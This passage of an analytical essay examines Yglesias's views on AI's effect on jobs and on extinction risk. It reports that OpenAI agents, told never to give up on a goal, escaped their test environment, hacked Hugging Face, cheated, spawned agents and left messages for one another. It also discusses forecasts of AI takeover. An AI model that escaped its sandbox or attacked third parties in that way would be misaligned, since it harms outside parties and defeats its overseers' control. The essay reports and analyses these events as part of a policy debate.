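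Goldman estimated that construction employment linked to data centers had risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

The losses are mostly where Yglesias expected them, in office work. Goldman found weaker employment in marketing, customer service, some tech jobs and graphic design, his mother's old trade. In August the bank still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Official figures from May showed employment down 0.2 percent in 18 occupations exposed to AI and up 0.8 percent everywhere else. Edwards called this illustrative but not definitive, because companies in those fields may also be holding back on hiring for fear of higher interest rates. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in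 early 2026, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, thought AI might be partly responsible.

Broader studies have found different results. Brookings described one in which unemployment rose less in the occupations most exposed to AI, and another in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations but had started falling in 2022. The economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) in July that most careful comparisons of affected and unaffected workers found no meaningful difference, though small-scale studies often found large gains in productivity. The sharp decline that Yglesias thought likely in February had not happened by December, though there had probably been a mild decline in a few occupations.

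His 2015 test for mass displacement of workers was whether output per hour surged. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported an annualized rate that looks like a surge, but quarterly figures are volatile. Over the full year the increase was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, put average growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year, above the 1.5 percent of the 2010s but below the boom that began in the mid-1990s. The pickup began while AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone. Productivity growth has tended to rise more in industries that use more AI, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Syverson noted that the economy had easily absorbed earlier technologies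 that added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but thought it might not cope with an extra 5 to 10.

He also warned that official figures may understate AI's effect at first, because companies pay staff to retrain and reorganize, and the statistics don't count the result as output. But those staff are employed, so this undercounting can't hide mass unemployment.

The 2015 test can detect mass unemployment, but it could miss the upheaval in white-collar work that Yglesias now expects. In a 2026 paper summarized by the blog Conversable Economist, Charles Jones argues that the tasks AI can't do will hold back growth. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that adds less than a percentage point a year. If everyone who lost an office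 job found other work, productivity growth might look much as it does now even as office work disappeared. But if they stayed idle, total hours would collapse and output per hour would soar.

It is too early to judge several of his other expectations. AI investment is still growing, so nobody has seen how the economy would cope with a slowdown, and any return of lawyers to teaching would take years. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman expects AI could displace that share of workers. Those layoffs may also come later, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A crash in AI investment could cause such a downturn. Office workers would then lose their jobs to software at the same time as electricians lost work on unfinished data centers.

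## His position on extinction risk and regulation in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, a reader asked Yglesias whether slowing AI would crash the economy. He answered that question but didn't address whether AI should be slowed. He took up that second question four days later, on September 14, in the Slow Boring post on rogue AI that also recalls his 2021 conversations. He wrote the post to help others understand the people who already think AI might kill everyone, and to advise those of them who work in the industry, rather than to convince skeptics.

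He calls these people safetyists. On September 10, Yglesias defined them as people who believe that AI will improve fast enough to transform the world and that this carries a nontrivial chance of human extinction. The term is loose enough to cover both someone who puts that chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 85 percent.

### The breach and the resignation

Two events had brought the subject into the news. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that work on a task for long periods without supervision) escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Noah Smith (2026) explained in *Roundup #87* that OpenAI had told the agents to pursue a single goal and never give up. They went to great lengths to cheat, started new agents and left messages for one another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026)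 dated the first attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August the public learned that the incident was much worse than the company had implied.

Some people in the technology industry saw the breach as a first step toward an AI takeover. Others compared it to the Morris Worm of 1988, an early program that spread across the internet and frightened people into improving their security. Smith thought the agents had been extremely obedient and that the problem was the difference between obeying people and doing what is good for them. This is close to what Yglesias took from the *Terminator* films in 2022, although "obedient" is a generous word for agents that cheated. The breach is good evidence that a machine can do harm while pursuing the goal people gave it, but much weaker evidence that such a machine could overpower humanity.

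Then, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Five days later, the blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views. Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad had called for new safety rules.

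Yglesias admitted that he had misjudged the story of the resignation. It hadn't seemed important to him at first, because he had known for years that Anthropic and OpenAI were full of people who believe their work might kill everyone.

### Why quitting got people's attention

The heads of the big AI companies have often warned that AI could be extremely dangerous, and most people have not believed them. Yglesias thinks this is because nearly everyone assumes that a person who thought AI was so dangerous would stop building it, so the warnings must be hype, or a bid for regulation that would protect the big companies from competition. Some on the left add that talk of catastrophe distracts people from job losses and biased algorithms. Casey Newton, who covers technology for Platformer, similarly granted in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that AI companies make flawed messengers. Coxon did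 what people expect of someone who holds these beliefs, so they could see he meant it.

This is plausible, but researchers had quit over safety before. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread drew 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which implies about 6 million for Leike. If quitting were enough to persuade people, the earlier resignation should have done far better. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, put more weight on timing. He wrote that people had been raising fears about AI for years with little effect, until the breach and a run of AI breakthroughs in 2026 made the public more receptive. He also thought that fear attracts attention.

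Yglesias allowed for some of this when he wrote that the Hugging Face breach had primed people to take the danger seriously, but he still called quitting the biggest factor. The comparison with Leike supports Lambert's view. Quitting may have been necessary for a reaction on this scale, though, because the public had ignored many warnings from people who stayed. The 169 million views also don't show how many people were persuaded, since many will have come from people who thought Coxon was wrong or who scrolled past.

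### Why worried people stay

Yglesias used the industry's history to explain why so few employees have left if so many agree with Coxon. In 2015 Google was the only serious AI developer, and it treated the work as a semi-academic side project. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others feared that a powerful and dangerous technology would end up belonging to one self-interested company, so they founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to build it themselves. Yglesias noted that thinking has since changed on one point, and people in AI safety now mostly agree that complete openness is unwise and that developers should test systems privately before releasing them.

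The reasoning makes sense for one person or one company. Suppose two companies each estimate a 20 percent chance of disaster if the other builds superintelligence first, 15 percent if they build it first themselves, and 5 percent if both slow down. Each has a reason to race as long as the other does, although both would rather slow down. A worried engineer who resigns doesn't change those numbers and may be replaced by someone less careful. But the same reasoning led to several developers where there had been one, which started the race Coxon complained about.

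Anthropic's response fits this pattern. Coxon's colleagues called his thread "broadly accurate", and the company's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. paddo concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. In 2022 and 2024, Yglesias treated the quarrel over AI risk as a dispute about facts. That describes the quarrel between safetyists and skeptics, but safetyists who estimate the danger similarly can still disagree completely about whether to keep working on AI.

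Yglesias himself was cautious about resignations. He wasn't sure that it would be a good idea for everyone with safety concerns to quit.

### The answer to Tyler Cowen

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, wanted a different proof of sincerity. In a post there, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he asked why people who predict catastrophe don't bet on falling markets. He made the challenge more specific in another post, *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026). He wrote that worriers should keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far out of the money. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only in a crash. Cowen thought most AI disasters would pass through a frightening middle stage, when the option's owner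 could profit.

Yglesias replied on September 10, predicting that Cowen would not be satisfied. He argued that the risk of extinction matters for policy, but that investors should care mostly about safetyists' other prediction, that AI will be transformative. That is why the advice he gets from safetyists is bullish and goes beyond buying Nvidia shares. Some recommend large bets on out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises very fast. He had also passed up advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. AI optimists would make the same bets for the same reason, while an investor who thinks AI is a bubble would disagree with both groups.

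An argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supports him. They reason that if people expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether people expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer or dead have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more. They found that rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is further off or markets are badly wrong. Their argument also suggests a bet of the kind Cowen wanted, against long-term bonds. If the real rate rose from 2 to 5 percent, a promise of $100 in 30 years would fall in value from about $55 to $23, and anyone who had bet against those bonds would gain, although an optimist could make the same bet.

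Yglesias's argument only half answers Cowen. It explains why a safetyist wouldn't bet against the market overall, but Cowen hadn't asked for that. He had told worriers to own shares and add the puts. He had also said that long positions, or bets on rising prices, would not count, because they earn a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong. Excluding them seems too dismissive. Cowen himself reported in the Free Press that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, had lost $35 billion within two weeks in July, and a call option becomes worthless if the boom never comes. People who make these bets are risking money on the safetyist forecast of a boom, though not on the forecast of catastrophe that follows it. Yglesias conceded that it was "a little embarrassing" for safetyists to be so hard to tell from optimists.

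Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how likely the buyer thinks a crash is. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $50 if the market halves within a year, so it breaks even on average if the chance of that is 2 percent. A safetyist who accepts 2 percent for ordinary crashes, and adds half a percentage point for an AI disaster that scares investors before it kills them, should expect to get back $1.25. But perhaps half of the market's 2 percent is the risk that an AI bubble bursts, and the safetyist thinks that risk is only half as large. The safetyist's estimate is then 1 percent for other crashes, 0.5 for the bubble and 0.5 for the disaster. The total is 2 percent, so the put only breaks even on average.

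Some safetyists say there would be no warning, because AI would control everything before anyone became alarmed. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answered that it is strange to see a disaster coming but assume nobody else will notice as the evidence accumulates. The reaction to Coxon supports Cowen, because the fear did spread. That fear could also hurt AI shares without any disaster, if frightened voters demanded strict rules. Yglesias was about to write that safety advocates finally had a political opening. Anyone who agrees with Yglesias has a reason to buy puts on AI companies, and his reply to Cowen doesn't address that reason.

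Cowen went further and suggested that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad. That is a guess about their motives, and many people never arrange their savings to match their opinions. Money that arrives shortly before the end of the world also isn't much of an incentive. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, which is better evidence of what he believes than an options trade would be.

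### Eccentrics and skeptics

Yglesias asked skeptics to explain why they doubt the danger rather than attack the people who warn of it. He complained that opponents of AI regulation call the early worriers weird or point out that they sound like science-fiction writers. He wrote that it is perfectly normal to feel that an intelligence greater than ours might be dangerous. But he considered it eccentric to have devoted a career to the idea ten years earlier, when superintelligence seemed far-fetched, much like founding a company nobody expects to succeed.

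He is right that these people's oddness is not evidence about the danger, since anyone who took up the subject that early would have looked odd, whether right or wrong. But he also credited them with great foresight about technology and business, which has made many of them very rich. That record supports their view that AI would become powerful, but it is not evidence that AI will kill anyone, because an optimist who joined the same company at the same time would be just as rich.

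In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) stated flatly that AI will not exterminate humanity. His article came out two days before Yglesias's and takes a very different view. Merchant thinks people should instead fear the companies, which are building tools for surveillance and for replacing workers. He wrote that they have let their systems hack other firms and have supplied the government with automatically generated kill lists. In his view, AI does these things because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to, not because it has an all-powerful mind of its own. He has long accused the industry of "doom marketing", using talk of extinction to impress investors and governments with the power of its products.

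Merchant's account works well for a kill list, which somebody ordered, but less well for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI chose the goal and is responsible for the result, but according to Smith and Thompson, nobody told the agents to attack another company. A machine can do something its owners never asked for without having an all-powerful mind. Doom marketing also doesn't easily explain why Coxon quit and called his employer irresponsible.

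Still, much of what Merchant wants doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. A company that can't stop its agents from breaking into other firms needs outside control either way. Merchant partly accepts this, since he thinks the fear of extinction may help the movement against the big technology companies. Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, disagreed that this fear helps in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He takes the industry's present harms seriously but thinks constant talk about the end of the world has made things worse.

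Marcus also came close to doing what Yglesias asked of skeptics. He defended Coxon against people who had lied about his career or called him a Democratic operative, then separated what Coxon could know, such as what his colleagues believe, from what lay outside his expertise. This distinction is useful because the resignation and the reaction inside the companies are strong evidence that many AI researchers fear extinction, but weaker evidence that they are right. The researchers work together, and often joined because they already shared this worry, so they didn't reach their views independently.

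### Slowing the sprint

Yglesias wants to prevent a "reckless sprint" to recursive self-improvement. In the post, he promises advice for worried AI professionals and the right order of steps for stopping it. In 2022 he had rejected an American ban because of the prospect of Chinese competition, and he had little else to propose. By 2026 he evidently had recommendations. Other writers don't seem to have quoted or discussed the steps, so it is unclear how he would now deal with China, or whether he would rely on laws, treaties or the companies themselves.

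He was right that there was a political opening, at least for proposals. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence. The opposition was also strong. In *Roundup #88*, Noah Smith (2026) listed five groups that opposed a slowdown. The first two were the Trump administration, which feared for economic growth, and investors. Yglesias had already argued that the administration's fear rested on bad economics.

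The debate that followed was largely about the event he had singled out. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon and thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This shows that a well-informed person shares the worry and thinks it urgent, but it is another forecast and can't confirm the ones Yglesias relied on. Because it gives a time frame, a year without a takeover would count somewhat against it, though not decisively, since Christiano said only that a takeover was possible.

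By late November, Noah Smith (2026) had grown skeptical that self-improvement was the right thing to argue about. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether self-improvement was near and whether to slow progress to prevent it. The summer's breach gives his doubt some support, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so without first building a more capable model. A rule that restricted only recursive self-improvement would not have stopped them.
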